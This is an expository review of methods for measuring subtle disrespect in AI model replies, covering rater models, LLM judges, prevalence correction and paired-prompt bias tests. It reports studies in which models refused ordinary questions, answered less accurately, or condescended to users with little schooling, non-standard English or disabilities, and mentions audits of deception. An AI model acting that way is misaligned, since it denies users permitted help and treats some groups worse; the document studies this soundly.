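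To estimate the severity of replies separately from the leniency of raters, researchers need raters to score some of the same replies. If one person sees only rude replies and another sees only polite ones, a high average from the first could mean that the replies were bad or that the rater was strict. Researchers also need to fix a zero point, such as by setting the average leniency to 0. Otherwise they could add one point to every severity and every leniency without changing any predicted score.

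Simple subtraction treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which may be wrong. Rasch models, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, avoid this assumption by working with the odds of choosing one answer over the next lower one. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied one to 50,070 social media comments. They recruited 11,143 raters, who answered ten questions about each comment, on matters ranging from respect and insult to violence and genocide. The model is

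log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability that a rater chooses answer k, and θ is how hateful the comment is. δ is the difficulty of the question. For example, a comment must be much worse to get a yes on genocide than on insult. τ_k is how hard it is to reach answer k from the one below. α describes the rater. Kennedy and colleagues call it "severity", but a higher value makes high ratings less likely, so it corresponds to leniency in the simpler model.

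Suppose θ is 1 and the other terms are 0. The odds of the higher answer are then e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, so a rater deciding between the two answers chooses the higher one 73% of the time. If the rater's α is 1 instead of 0, the odds are even.

Each rater saw 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set, which linked all the raters. The resulting comment scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that raters need to be consistent, so that the model can adjust for their strictness, but don't need to agree with each other. On this view, the two raters in the alpha example, who differed by a constant two points, are ideal.

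A similar scale for assistants would need different questions. On the hate speech scale, disrespect is near the mild end of a range that extends to calls for genocide, so almost every assistant reply would fall within a small part of it. The adapted incivility items could provide questions of varying difficulty, from whether the reply ignored something the user said to whether it belittled them.

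The more serious limitation is that the basic Rasch model assumes each rater has one level of strictness for everything. Sap and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption is often false, and when it is, the adjusted score for a divisive reply still averages the ratings of people who disagree. Researchers can test for the problem by adding a term for each pairing of a rater with a group that comments are aimed at. Sachdeva and Boudol did this for nine language models and 14 groups, and 82 of the 126 terms differed significantly from zero. All nine models, for example, were stricter about comments aimed at Muslims than their general strictness would predict. The same method would work for human raters and for kinds of assistant reply.

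### Observers and recipients

Everyone in these studies rated text addressed to someone else. That could matter a great deal when rating disrespect, because the recipient knows whether they were upset, what they had already tried and how often they had seen the phrase before.

Observers react to mild incivility. In *Observing Workplace Incivility* (Reich and Hershcovis, 2014), 60 people each watched two supposed colleagues exchange ideas online. In one version, a colleague dismissed the other's suggestions with remarks such as "Umm... that actually sounds really boring". Observers of that version rated the rude colleague as less suitable for a job and assigned that colleague more of a tedious typing task. In a second experiment, with 48 people and live actors, observers again evaluated the rude person more negatively, but they did not use extra hot sauce to punish that person when given the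 chance.

Neither experiment found a significant direct change in how observers treated the target. Observers seem to have been annoyed at the offender rather than motivated to compensate the target. A rater's score may likewise reflect disapproval of the assistant more than an estimate of how the user felt. Annoyance could also carry over, leading raters who see one rude reply to mark down the next few from the same assistant. Researchers can reduce this carryover by shuffling replies and hiding which model wrote them.

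Reich and Hershcovis couldn't test whether observers and targets agree, because the targets were actors or scripted messages. To test this directly for assistants, researchers would ask users to rate replies they had just received, then give the same conversations to outside raters. The sarcasm dataset in the 2025 competition has a similar design, with about 7,000 responses rated by both the people who wrote them and four to six observers. However, it compares observers with the writer of a response, not with the person it was addressed to.

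If such a test shows that observers score every reply half a point lower than recipients do, researchers can add half a point to the observers' scores. If the two groups rank replies differently, no constant correction will work, and outside ratings will be a poor substitute for asking users. The two groups would probably rank the reassurance reply differently, because its effect depends on the user's state.

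### Does keeping every view leave a standard?

One might object that reporting a label distribution avoids the question of whether a reply was condescending. A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and can't settle that question just by knowing that 35% of raters found the reply condescending. If every opinion counts, there may be no basis for saying that an assistant has failed. Some opinions also seem to deserve less weight. Few people would want a measure of racism to depend on how many raters hold racist beliefs.

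The usual answer is that a report can state whose judgement it uses. For example, it could say that 4% of sampled replies would be scored 2 or higher by at least 30% of weekly users in the United States. That standard is definite, and another team could check it. A majority vote also relies on particular people's judgement, that of whoever was in the rater pool, and it uses a 50% cutoff that researchers seldom defend. If 35% of users object to a reply, it passes at a cutoff of 50% and fails at 30%.

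For measurement, this answers the objection if researchers fix the population and the cutoff before they see the ratings. Otherwise a developer could try several panels and publish the most flattering result. Small groups also need separate figures. If a group makes up 5% of users and all of them find a reply demeaning, the share of all users who find it demeaning can be as low as 5%, far below any likely cutoff.

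To judge whether an assistant behaves as it should, a developer needs rules and people trained to apply them. If those people disagree, that is a reason to clarify the rules or the training. The experts in the chatbot safety study had this role, since they were from the team that writes the rating guidelines. A developer could publish both the share of replies that break its rules and the share that a stated group of users would object to. The reassurance reply, for example, might break no rule and still offend a third of the people who receive it.

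## Can a language model judge subtle disrespect?

A model judge can tell openly mocking replies from ordinary ones, and its scores for them agree closely with people's. There is much less evidence that it can find an occasional mild slight among polite replies, which is harder and is what developers need. How trustworthy its results are depends on its instructions, the human ratings it has to match, and whether researchers correct for its mistakes.

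### Setting up a judge

To set up a model judge, researchers write a prompt that contains criteria, a scale, the reply, and as much of the conversation as they choose to include. Many also add examples that people have scored. The judge returns a score, sometimes with a reason.

A language model asked only whether a reply is "respectful" has to use its own idea of respect, which may be little more than politeness. Researchers can instead give it narrower criteria adapted from incivility scales, such as whether the reply soothes distress the user hasn't expressed. They can also have it quote the offending words, so that a person can check each flag quickly.

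Scored examples show what the points on the scale mean. For subtle disrespect, the most useful examples are probably those a judge is likely to get wrong, such as a blunt correction with a low disrespect score and a gentle but patronising reply with a high one.

A judge needs the earlier messages in a conversation to assess a phrase like "As I already explained", but it shouldn't see hidden instructions about the assistant's tone. If it can read an instruction telling the assistant to be sarcastic, it may score the instruction instead of the reply.

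Finally, researchers compare the judge's scores with human ratings of replies that were not among the examples. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) made this comparison in quite different ways.

| | Deng and colleagues | Reani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
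| Closest measure to disrespect | Respectful tone, 1 to 10 | Inappropriate communication, 1 to 7 |
| Context | The whole conversation | The user's last message |
| Human comparison | Average of three annotators | Average of five raters |
| Rank correlation with that average | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The judges in the two studies had tasks of very different difficulty, so the gap between 0.54 and 0.90 does not show that DeepSeek-V3 is the better judge.

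### Respectful tone in tense conversations

Deng and colleagues studied how chatbots cope with users who defend bad behaviour and become more hostile as they talk. They drew 298 user profiles from existing dialogues and had a language model play these users in conversations with five chatbots. GPT-4o then scored the replies on four qualities, including respectful tone, defined as respectful, professional and safe expression without bias, aggression or sarcasm. GPT-4o's own replies averaged 8.4 for tone, three versions of Meta's Llama averaged between 7.8 and 8.0, and a small model called Cosmo averaged 4.6.

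Three trained annotators checked the judge by rating 70 of the conversations using the same instructions. The study reports two figures for respectful tone, 0.675 and 0.537, which measure different things.

The figure of 0.675 concerns only the annotators. It is an intraclass correlation that estimates the reliability of the average of their three ratings. Roughly two thirds of the variation in those averages reflects differences between conversations, and the rest comes from inconsistency between annotators. The correlation ignores constant differences in how strict the annotators are. A single annotator's ratings are less reliable than the average of three, with an estimated reliability of 0.675 / (3 − 2 × 0.675), or about 0.41, by the standard conversion.

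The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the annotators' average scores is 0.537. It would be 1 if both ranked the conversations in the same order and 0 if the orders were unrelated.

The judge's correlation of 0.537 looks mediocre partly because the human ratings it was compared with are unreliable. If the annotators are interchangeable, one annotator's ratings should correlate at about 0.49 with the average of the other two, and the same approximate calculation gives about 0.50 for the judge. The judge therefore did about as well as another annotator would have, although one annotator's ratings are not a very good measure of tone.

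Part of that agreement may also come from easy cases. The 70 conversations came from all the chatbots, and anyone who noticed that Cosmo was much worse than the others would get a fair amount of the ranking right. When Deng and colleagues repeated the scoring with Google's Gemini 2.5, the ranking of the chatbots stayed broadly the same, but the small differences in tone changed. A version of Llama trained for emotional support had the best tone score of the three Llama models with GPT-4o as judge and the worst with Gemini. Two successive versions of an assistant may well differ by amounts this small.

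The definition of respectful tone is another problem. Deng and colleagues read the conversations and found chatbots that repeated a refusal word for word, or followed sympathy with "Stealing is never okay." A user could easily find this dismissive or preachy. Yet the chatbots scored best on tone, since a lecture can be free of bias, aggression and sarcasm. The reassurance reply would presumably score high too.

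### Sarcastic and cold assistants

Reani and colleagues studied whether instructions about an assistant's manner keep working in long conversations. They had three models answer 10,000 scripted user messages in their default style, as a sarcastic persona and as a cold, machine-like one, which produced 90,000 replies. The sarcastic persona had to give sound advice while implying that the user's question was naive or poorly thought out. That is close to a definition of condescension, which is more relevant here than swearing or threats.

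Five people first rated 36 replies and explained their ratings. For each new reply for the judge to score, the system retrieved three of these as examples, with all five people's ratings and reasons. The judge received the user's last message but not the persona's instructions, so that it would score only the reply.

The system partly defeated this precaution by choosing examples with the same persona as the new reply. When the judge scored a sarcastic reply, its examples showed how people had rated other sarcastic replies, and it could have done fairly well by giving similar numbers. Repeating the test with randomly chosen examples would show how much the matching helped.

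On held-out replies, the judge's scores for inappropriate communication had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with the mean human rating and were off by 0.6 points on average. The correlation was 0.91 for negative emotion and 0.88 for harm. The judge did much worse at rating how humanlike a reply seemed, with a correlation of 0.54 and an average error of 2 points. Human raters also disagreed more about how humanlike replies seemed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59 compared with 0.94 for inappropriate communication.

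These results show that the judge can recognise replies from an assistant told to annoy people, but not that it can detect a slight in an ordinary reply, because correlations are higher when the replies differ more. Early in the conversations, the sarcastic instructions raised the judge's scores for inappropriate communication by 3.4 to 4.6 points on the seven-point scale, a difference so large that an error of 0.6 points hardly matters.

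A judge's correlation with people's scores depends partly on how much those scores vary. Suppose people's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across a mixture of sarcastic and ordinary replies, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. The correlation is 2 / √(2² + 0.8²), or about 0.93. If people's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.4 among the ordinary replies, the same errors lower the correlation to 0.4 / √(0.4² + 0.8²), or about 0.45. A developer who wants to screen ordinary replies should validate the judge on ordinary replies, with enough mild slights among them to measure how many it finds.

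### Is the mean a fair target?

Both studies compared their judge with an average of human ratings. For inappropriate communication, averaging probably did little harm in the study by Reani and colleagues, since the raters nearly always agreed. It could do more harm with the reassurance reply. If five people rate that reply 1, 1, 1, 6 and 6 for disrespect, the mean is 3. A judge that gives it a 3 is then counted as correct, although nobody gave that rating. A judge that gives it a 1 is counted as off by 2 points, although it agrees with three of the five people.

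Researchers who choose judges by how well they match the mean human rating will tend to pick ones that give divisive replies a middling score. Such judges may be acceptable for comparing the average tone of two models, but not for counting the replies that would offend at least 30% of users, because a mean doesn't show how the ratings are distributed.

For replies that divide raters, a better target for the judge is the distribution of their labels, which systems in the 2025 competition on disagreement tried to predict. This distribution will be distorted too if raters saw two reasonable answers but had to choose one. Reani and colleagues' judge received all five ratings of each example but still returned a single number. The spread of a judge's answers over many runs is not a safe substitute for human disagreement, because a model's random variation need not resemble the differences between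 people.

### What a developer's audit covers

Anthropic uses model judges in what it calls an automated behavioural audit. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes about 2,300 sessions for each model tested. In each session, an investigator model works through one of about 1,150 scenarios, often by playing a user, and tries to draw out interesting behaviour from the model under test. A judge model then scores the session on several dozen dimensions.

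Most of the dimensions concern misuse, deception and reckless actions, but one group covers character traits, including warmth (a positive attitude toward the user even in disagreement) and support for users' independent decisions. No dimension is called condescension or disrespect, although Anthropic's constitution for Claude names condescension as a fault.

Some of the existing dimensions would catch part of it. An assistant that second-guesses every decision should score low on supporting autonomy, and one that brushes off harmless questions should do badly on unnecessary refusals. But the reassurance reply might raise the warmth score. The same document reports a comparison with other developers' models on six measures, using Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. The measures included sycophancy and deception, but none was about tone.

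Anthropic seems aware of the difficulty. The Mythos Preview document includes a new section of staff impressions, on the grounds that subtle aspects of a model's character are "often difficult to capture in formal evaluations".

By September the audit had grown to about 4,100 sessions and 2,100 scenarios, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The judge scores every session on almost every dimension, even those that hardly apply, so the scores depend heavily on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic therefore considers them "valuable primarily for comparing models". A warmth score of 8 out of 10 does not mean that 80% of a model's replies are warm, or that few are insulting.

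Anthropic also accepts that no feasible number of sessions could characterise the rarest behaviours, but mild slights are probably not that rare. If 1% of replies contained one, thousands of sessions could reveal plenty of them, provided the scenarios resembled ordinary use and the judge was set up to detect them.

An average could hide rare slights. Suppose an old model scores 7.5 for warmth on every reply, while a new one scores 8 on 99 replies out of 100 and 2 on the other. The new model's average is 7.94, so it looks like an improvement, although one reply in 100 now snubs the user. Scoring whole sessions makes this worse, because one session can contain dozens of conversations. To find rare slights, a developer would have to score single replies and report the share below some cutoff.

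### Judges with the same manners

A model used as a judge may favour its own replies, which researchers call self-preference. Deng and colleagues found no strong sign of it. Averaged over the four qualities, GPT-4o's replies led the next-best chatbot's by 0.52 points when GPT-4o was the judge and by 0.46 when Gemini was. In its April audit, Anthropic used both Mythos Preview and an older Claude model as investigator and judge, and saw no indication that either favoured itself. But because both are Claude models, the comparison couldn't reveal a preference they share for Claude's manners.

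The design used by Reani and colleagues is more open to bias. DeepSeek-V3 was both the judge and one of the three models under test. It also wrote the users' messages and produced all 36 examples that humans rated. This doesn't prove that the scores are biased, but researchers would need human ratings of the other two models' replies as well to rule bias out.

A fault that all the models share would be harder to detect. If every developer has trained its assistant to treat unrequested reassurance as kind, judges from three companies may all approve of "you're not broken", and their agreement will look like evidence that the phrase is respectful. Swapping one judge for another can't expose this, so researchers need ratings from people, preferably users who received such replies.

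There is also evidence that "respect" is an unusually ambiguous word for model judges. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of replies. The models chose the better reply in each pair and decided which one had more of each of 87 attributes. They made every attribute comparison twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and the study used only the answers that stayed the same. The main analysis left out two small models because they picked the second reply about 80% of the time regardless of content.

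When two judges preferred different replies, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons on average. The table shows four attributes closely related to subtle disrespect.

| Attribute | Agreement on all pairs | Agreement when judges preferred different replies |
|---|---|---|
| Moralising tendency | 96% | 96% |
| Warmth | 93% | 90% |
| Politeness | 92% | 89% |
| Respectfulness | 88% | 72% |

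Agreement on respectfulness falls by 16 points when the judges disagree about which reply is better, while agreement on politeness falls by only 3. Judges may tend to call whichever reply they prefer more respectful, or they may have different ideas of respect that affect which reply they prefer. Either way, a respectfulness score partly measures general quality. Even the 72% figure somewhat overstates agreement, because both judges gave a stable answer about respectfulness in only 12% of the comparisons where they preferred different replies.

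This is a good reason to ask judges narrow questions. Whether a reply moralises seems much clearer to them than whether it is respectful, though they could agree with one another and still be wrong. To combine narrow answers into one verdict, Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and learned each attribute's weight from labelled data. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Researchers could use the same method with ratings from users, so that users' reactions would determine how much unrequested reassurance counts against a reply. The method would not help with slights that the judge fails to notice.

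### From flags to prevalence

Like the condescension classifiers, even a fairly accurate judge will give a misleading count when slights are rare. Two rates describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of disrespectful replies that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. Suppose that sensitivity is 70%, specificity is 97%, and 1% of replies are disrespectful by the standard the researchers have chosen. Out of 10,000 replies:

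| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrespectful | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 367 | 9,633 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 367 replies, or 3.67%, which is more than three times the true prevalence. Only 70 of those flags, about 19%, are correct.

If researchers know the two rates, they can work backwards. The flag rate is the sum of correct and false flags:

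flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0367 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0067 / 0.67, which is 1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The correction fixes the overall estimate but doesn't show which of the 367 flags are wrong.

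The answer is only as good as the two rates, and when slights are rare, a small error in specificity does far more damage than a larger error in sensitivity. Here the true rates are still 70% and 97%, but the researchers have one of them wrong:

| Rates the researchers assume | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity 60%, specificity 97% | 1.2% |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 97% | 0.9% |
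| Sensitivity 70%, specificity 98% | 2.5% |
| Sensitivity 70%, specificity 96% | −0.5% |

A ten-point error in sensitivity barely changes the estimate, but a one-point error in specificity either more than doubles it or makes it negative, which is impossible. A one-point error is plausible, because measuring specificity on 1,000 acceptable replies gives a 95% margin of error of about one point either way. To reduce that margin to a fifth of a point, people would have to label about 28,000 replies.

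The judge's sensitivity and specificity also have to be measured on the right kind of reply. If the judge is tested on replies from an assistant told to mock people, its measured sensitivity will be higher than its sensitivity to mild slights, so the corrected estimate of prevalence will be too low. Specificity can also change between models. Suppose a developer releases a blunter assistant that is no more disrespectful than the last, but the judge wrongly flags some of its short answers as rude, and specificity drops to 96%. The flag rate rises to 4.66%. If the developer corrects that rate using the old specificity, the estimated prevalence is 2.5%, and the new assistant appears more than twice as disrespectful as the old one.

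Checking some of the judge's work by hand on each new model avoids relying on old error rates. In the example, people could read all 367 flagged replies and a random 1,000 of those that passed. They would find 70 slights among the flagged replies and, on average, about three in the random sample. At that rate, the 9,633 replies that passed would contain roughly 30 missed slights, so the total is about 100, or 1%. The margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if people had read 1,367 replies chosen at random without a judge. The judge improves the estimate only modestly, but it also helps the developer find 70 slights to study, while the 1,367 random replies would contain about 14.

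## Do assistants show more disrespect to some users than to others?

Two studies from 2024 found that AI models were more condescending to people who wrote in non-standard English or said they had little schooling. Developers have since replaced the models in those studies. Newer research still finds that replies depend on who seems to be asking, but it mostly measures refusals and missing content. It is therefore unclear whether current assistants talk down to some groups more than others.

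Comparing groups is useful partly because it doesn't require establishing intent. A single slight has many innocent explanations, but few of them account for one group receiving more slights than another.

### Selective incivility at work

In *Unseen injustice*, Cortina (2008) argued that incivility can be a veiled form of sexism and racism, a pattern known as selective incivility. If a manager cuts a woman off in a meeting, the manager may be in a hurry, or may cut everyone off. But if the manager cuts women off twice as often as men over many meetings, haste and general rudeness don't explain the difference, because they should affect everybody. The cause may be prejudice, or it could be that the women have more junior jobs and the manager interrupts junior staff.

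Surveys mostly support the theory, though the differences are small. *Selective Incivility as Modern Discrimination in Organizations* covered 16,519 people in a city government, a law enforcement agency and the US military. Gender and race predicted who experienced incivility, but age did not. In the pooled data of Yao and colleagues, incivility had a correlation of 0.05 with being a woman and 0.04 with belonging to a racial minority. With equal numbers of men and women, a correlation of 0.05 means that a randomly chosen woman reports more incivility than a randomly chosen man about 53% of the time. Education made no detectable difference, while working somewhere that tolerates incivility had a much stronger correlation (0.38). One exception to the theory, cited by Cortina and colleagues, is a study in which Hispanic women reported less incivility than Hispanic men or non-Hispanic white women.

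These surveys cannot hold the situation constant, because men and women often have different jobs and colleagues and may differ in what they notice or report. Someone who receives a rude remark also can't easily tell whether the same colleague would have treated somebody else differently. Lopez-Alvarez, Cardador and Restubog write in *Do women perceive incivility from men as selective?* that it is unclear whether women themselves interpret incivility from men as gender bias. With an assistant, researchers can repeat the same encounter and change only the user.

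### How a paired-prompt test works

In a paired-prompt test, researchers send an assistant the same request twice, in separate conversations, and change one feature of the user. Suppose they write 500 everyday questions about computers, such as how to keep the top row of a spreadsheet in view. In one version of each question the user mentions being 74 (group A), and in the other the user mentions being 34 (group B). The right answer is the same for both. Raters then mark each reply as condescending or not, with these invented results:

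| | Condescending to B | Not condescending to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condescending to A | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Not condescending to A | 12 | 450 | 462 |
| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

Assistants vary their wording at random, so two replies can differ even if the user's age has no effect. In that case, a pair with only one condescending reply is like a coin toss, with equal chances of falling on either side. There are 42 such pairs, so the expected split is 21 to 21. McNemar's test measures how far the real split is from an even one:

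(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 = 7.7

The p-value is just under 0.006, so if age made no difference, fewer than 6 tests in 1,000 would produce a split this uneven. The other 458 pairs favour neither group, so they don't enter the formula, but they do affect the overall rates, which are 7.6% for group A and 4.0% for group B. The difference is 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points.

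This is good evidence that mentioning the higher age makes condescending replies to these questions more common, but it doesn't prove that any particular reply was condescending because of the user's age. If chance produced the 12 pairs that went against group B, it probably also produced about 12 of the 30 that went against group A. That leaves about 18 due to age, with no way to tell which ones. Like records of many meetings in the manager's case, the test can detect a pattern without settling the intent behind a single reply.

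The result also does not show why the pattern exists, or whether it would appear with medical questions or with older people who never mention their age. It relies on the 500 questions being separate pieces of evidence. If researchers sent 50 questions ten times each, one question that happened to draw condescending replies could account for much of the gap.

Raters can also create a difference in scores between users. If they know which user is 74, they may expect condescension and find it, so it is better to hide the age. But sometimes the reply mentions the age, and some slights, such as explaining the basics to an expert, are apparent only to a rater who knows the user's background. In those cases, researchers could give all raters the same reply but tell some the user's true age and others a false one. If the scores change with the stated age, part of the gap comes from the raters' expectations.

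### Ten varieties of English

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, compared replies to standard American and British English with replies to eight other varieties, including Indian, Jamaican, Nigerian and African American English. They collected about 50 informal messages in each variety from letters, text messages and social media, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. At least 11 native speakers of each variety then rated replies on nine qualities, using five-point scales.

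On average, raters found replies to non-standard varieties of English 15% more condescending than replies to standard ones. All eight non-standard varieties scored worse than the two standard ones, with Jamaican and Singaporean English among the worst. Raters also found the replies to non-standard varieties 25% more demeaning and rated them 9% worse on comprehension of the message.

The 15% is a gap between average ratings, not the share of replies that were condescending. For example, if replies to the standard varieties averaged 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, a 15% gap would mean replies to the other varieties averaged 2.3. The percentage also depends on how researchers number the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same ratings would be 1.0 and 1.3, a gap of 30%. Reporting the gap in this example as 0.3 points would be clearer.

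Fleisig and colleagues used messages that native speakers had actually written, which makes the study more realistic than most. But the messages in each variety were about different things, and different people rated the replies to each, so it was not a paired test. If Jamaican raters are stricter than American ones, equally condescending replies could get different ratings.

If a model understands the writer's dialect poorly, its reply could also seem condescending, for instance by explaining something the writer already knew. One possible cause, according to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), is that when developers filter harmful text out of training data, they disproportionately remove text by or about minorities, which can leave models worse at understanding minority dialects.

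Oddly, raters also found the replies to non-standard varieties 10% more respectful. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that people may find standard English respectful in itself. If so, a formal reply can seem both respectful and condescending. Had raters been asked only about respect, GPT-3.5 would have appeared to favour speakers of non-standard English.

There is less evidence about GPT-4, which Fleisig and colleagues tested only with an instruction to match the style of the message. Under that instruction, its replies were not rated significantly more or less condescending than those of GPT-3.5.

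### Users with little schooling

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, came closer to a paired test. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B the same 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short biography before each question, varying the user's education, English proficiency or country, and included a control with no biography. The biographies described Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard PhD; Jimmy from Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'"; and Alexei from a Russian village, who speaks English "but not fancy, yes?", among others.

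Claude refused 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% in the control. It refused 3.01% of those from less educated Americans, so less education alone did not make Claude refuse more often. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of the questions from every group.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues then coded the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, but in less than 1% of its refusals to highly educated users and less than 1% of the other models' refusals. If that rate also holds for the less educated foreign users, Claude gave them a condescending refusal on about 4.8% of all questions.

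Some examples clearly fit the definition of condescension. Claude told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It declined to tell another user when ovulation occurs and suggested finding a subject closer to the user's interests, which included fishing and old cars.

Other examples are harder to interpret. In reply to a question about amniotic eggs, Claude wrote, "My schoolin' mostly focused on more practical things". This sounds more like Claude speaking as the user than talking down to them. The biography and the question were in one message, so the model may have continued in the biography's voice. A real person would probably feel mocked either way, but condescension and role-play would need different fixes. Several of the published examples answer the question in imitation broken English, so it isn't clear that all the replies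 counted in the 43.74% were refusals.

A language model wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. In a stricter comparison, they wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and nearly the same wording, and changed only the education. Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for a highly educated Iranian but only 69.3% for a less educated one. For Americans, the figures were 94.1% and 91.7%. GPT-4 showed no significant differences.

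In the adapted incivility items, exclusion becomes giving some users less information than others. A user who received only the worse answer could not know that Claude had given someone else a better one.

### Later studies

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested whether models react to a person's identity or to the person stating it. They had Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 complete 2,219 sentence openings on race, gender, religion and politics. Some prompts included a short biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Instead of a biography, others gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

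Qwen never refused. Gemma refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white. Writing the instruction in African American English barely raised its refusal rate. Very few of Gemma's 1,743 refusals cited a rule, and all but 38 were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt when Gemma already had it.

Adding a biography to a request also affected Gemma's behaviour more than changing the race in the biography did. Gemma evaded about 4% of the standard English requests without a biography, about 19% of those with a white or Singaporean biography, and about 29% of those with a Black one. People rarely state their race and job before asking for a sentence about anarchism, so the model may have been reacting partly to the oddity of the request. This is a reason to compare biographies with each other rather than with no biography,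 and to be cautious about applying the results to ordinary conversations.

The dialect prompts were artificial as well. Haq and Saldías wrote them with a language model's help, and one begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". They did not measure condescension, but they describe one reply in which Gemma wished the Black user good luck with his sales work. They interpret its tone as chaperoning, though a single example could be chance.

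The newer evidence on disability points to something closer to condescension. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) reports that when users disclosed a disability, models' answers contained less technical material, especially in physics, mathematics and art. The loss of content was larger than the change in tone. Disclosing the disability earlier in the conversation had more effect than stating it directly before the question, even when the question had nothing to do with the disability. The analysis accounted for repeated use of the same questions, so a few unusual ones are less likely to explain the result.

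Some assistants also remember what users tell them, so a disclosure might affect conversations long afterward. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), which studies this kind of memory, cites earlier research in which disabled people found models' explanations of ableism "cold, calculated, and condescending".

*AccessEval* (2025) found larger differences, but they are harder to interpret. It compared neutral questions with versions that mentioned a disability, and replies about hearing impairments were over 67% more negative in sentiment. Mentioning a disability can change the request, as when someone asks for a phone suited to a deaf person instead of just a phone. Software that measures sentiment may also count words such as "loss" and "impairment" as negative, even in a respectful reply.

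There is less evidence about age. *GrandGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for older users, counts "elderspeak" (speaking to older adults as if they were toddlers) as a violation, but that rule doesn't show whether older users receive more of it than younger ones. There seems to be no published test that changes only the user's age. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) had models play an old person talking to a young one. Some replies used "honey" and "kid", but these examples come from three scenarios picked because the replies had changed the most.

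A difference in how one model treats users may not appear in other models. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) compared replies to students, faculty, alumni and outside users. Some models varied their use of "thank" and "dear" with the type of user, while Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did not. However, those words are a poor measure of condescension.

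### Simpler replies that users may want

A difference between groups isn't necessarily a fault. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that models tend to mirror the vocabulary and organisation of a user's prompt, so people who write with a narrower vocabulary get replies that use one too. Someone still learning English may welcome such a reply because it is easier to read. But someone else may use simple words because they are typing on a phone.

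One way to tell accommodation from condescension is to check whether the reply keeps the content. An answer about the water cycle can use short words and still cover evaporation, condensation and precipitation. If it leaves out condensation because the user mentioned a disability, the assistant has judged what the user can understand. The loss of technical content in *I Am Not a Kiddo!* is therefore more worrying than simpler wording would be. Claude's refusal to discuss ovulation is also hard to see as accommodation, since the user had asked about it.

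Even a complete answer can be patronising, so researchers should ask members of group A which reply in each pair they would rather receive, without revealing which one the assistant wrote for their group. The assistant may have judged the group well if most choose the simpler reply, but it has misjudged them if most choose the other. Researchers could also add a version in which the user asks for plain language, to see whether the assistant simplifies as much for people who didn't ask.

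Imitating users' style does not reliably make replies more respectful. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the style of each message, ratings for stereotyping rose by 9% and ratings for comprehension fell by 6%. One Singaporean rater found an exaggerated imitation of Singlish "slightly cringeworthy".

### Equal treatment can still be bad treatment

A paired test measures only the difference between groups. Suppose the test with 500 questions had found 12 condescending replies only to group A, 12 only to group B, and 200 pairs in which both replies were condescending. McNemar's statistic would be 0, although the assistant had talked down to each group 42% of the time. Similarly, if GPT-5.2 Instant told everyone who asked about dating that they weren't broken, a comparison between groups would show no difference. A developer could also close a gap by making the assistant more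 condescending to the group it had treated better. Reports should therefore give the rate for each group as well as the difference.

A small test can also miss a real difference. With 100 pairs instead of 500 and roughly the same proportions, the split might be 6 to 2. McNemar's statistic would be 2 (p-value about 0.16), so the researchers would probably report no significant difference.

Disrespect can also harm some users more than others even when an assistant shows it to all of them equally often. Cortina and colleagues cite a study of retail workers in which customers were no ruder to minority employees than to white ones, but the rudeness caused more stress for minority employees who identified strongly with their racial group. Similarly, "Let me put this simply" may bother Alexei more than it bothers Dr. Williams, because Alexei has probably heard it before.

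## Does disrespect escalate over a conversation?

Among people, one slight tends to provoke another, but the measured effects are small and fade within hours. There is little evidence that ordinary exchanges grow steadily worse. Language models also adjust to a user's tone, but most studies of this have measured the quality of replies rather than how respectful they are, so it is unclear whether rude users get a more disrespectful assistant. A fairly simple experiment could test this.

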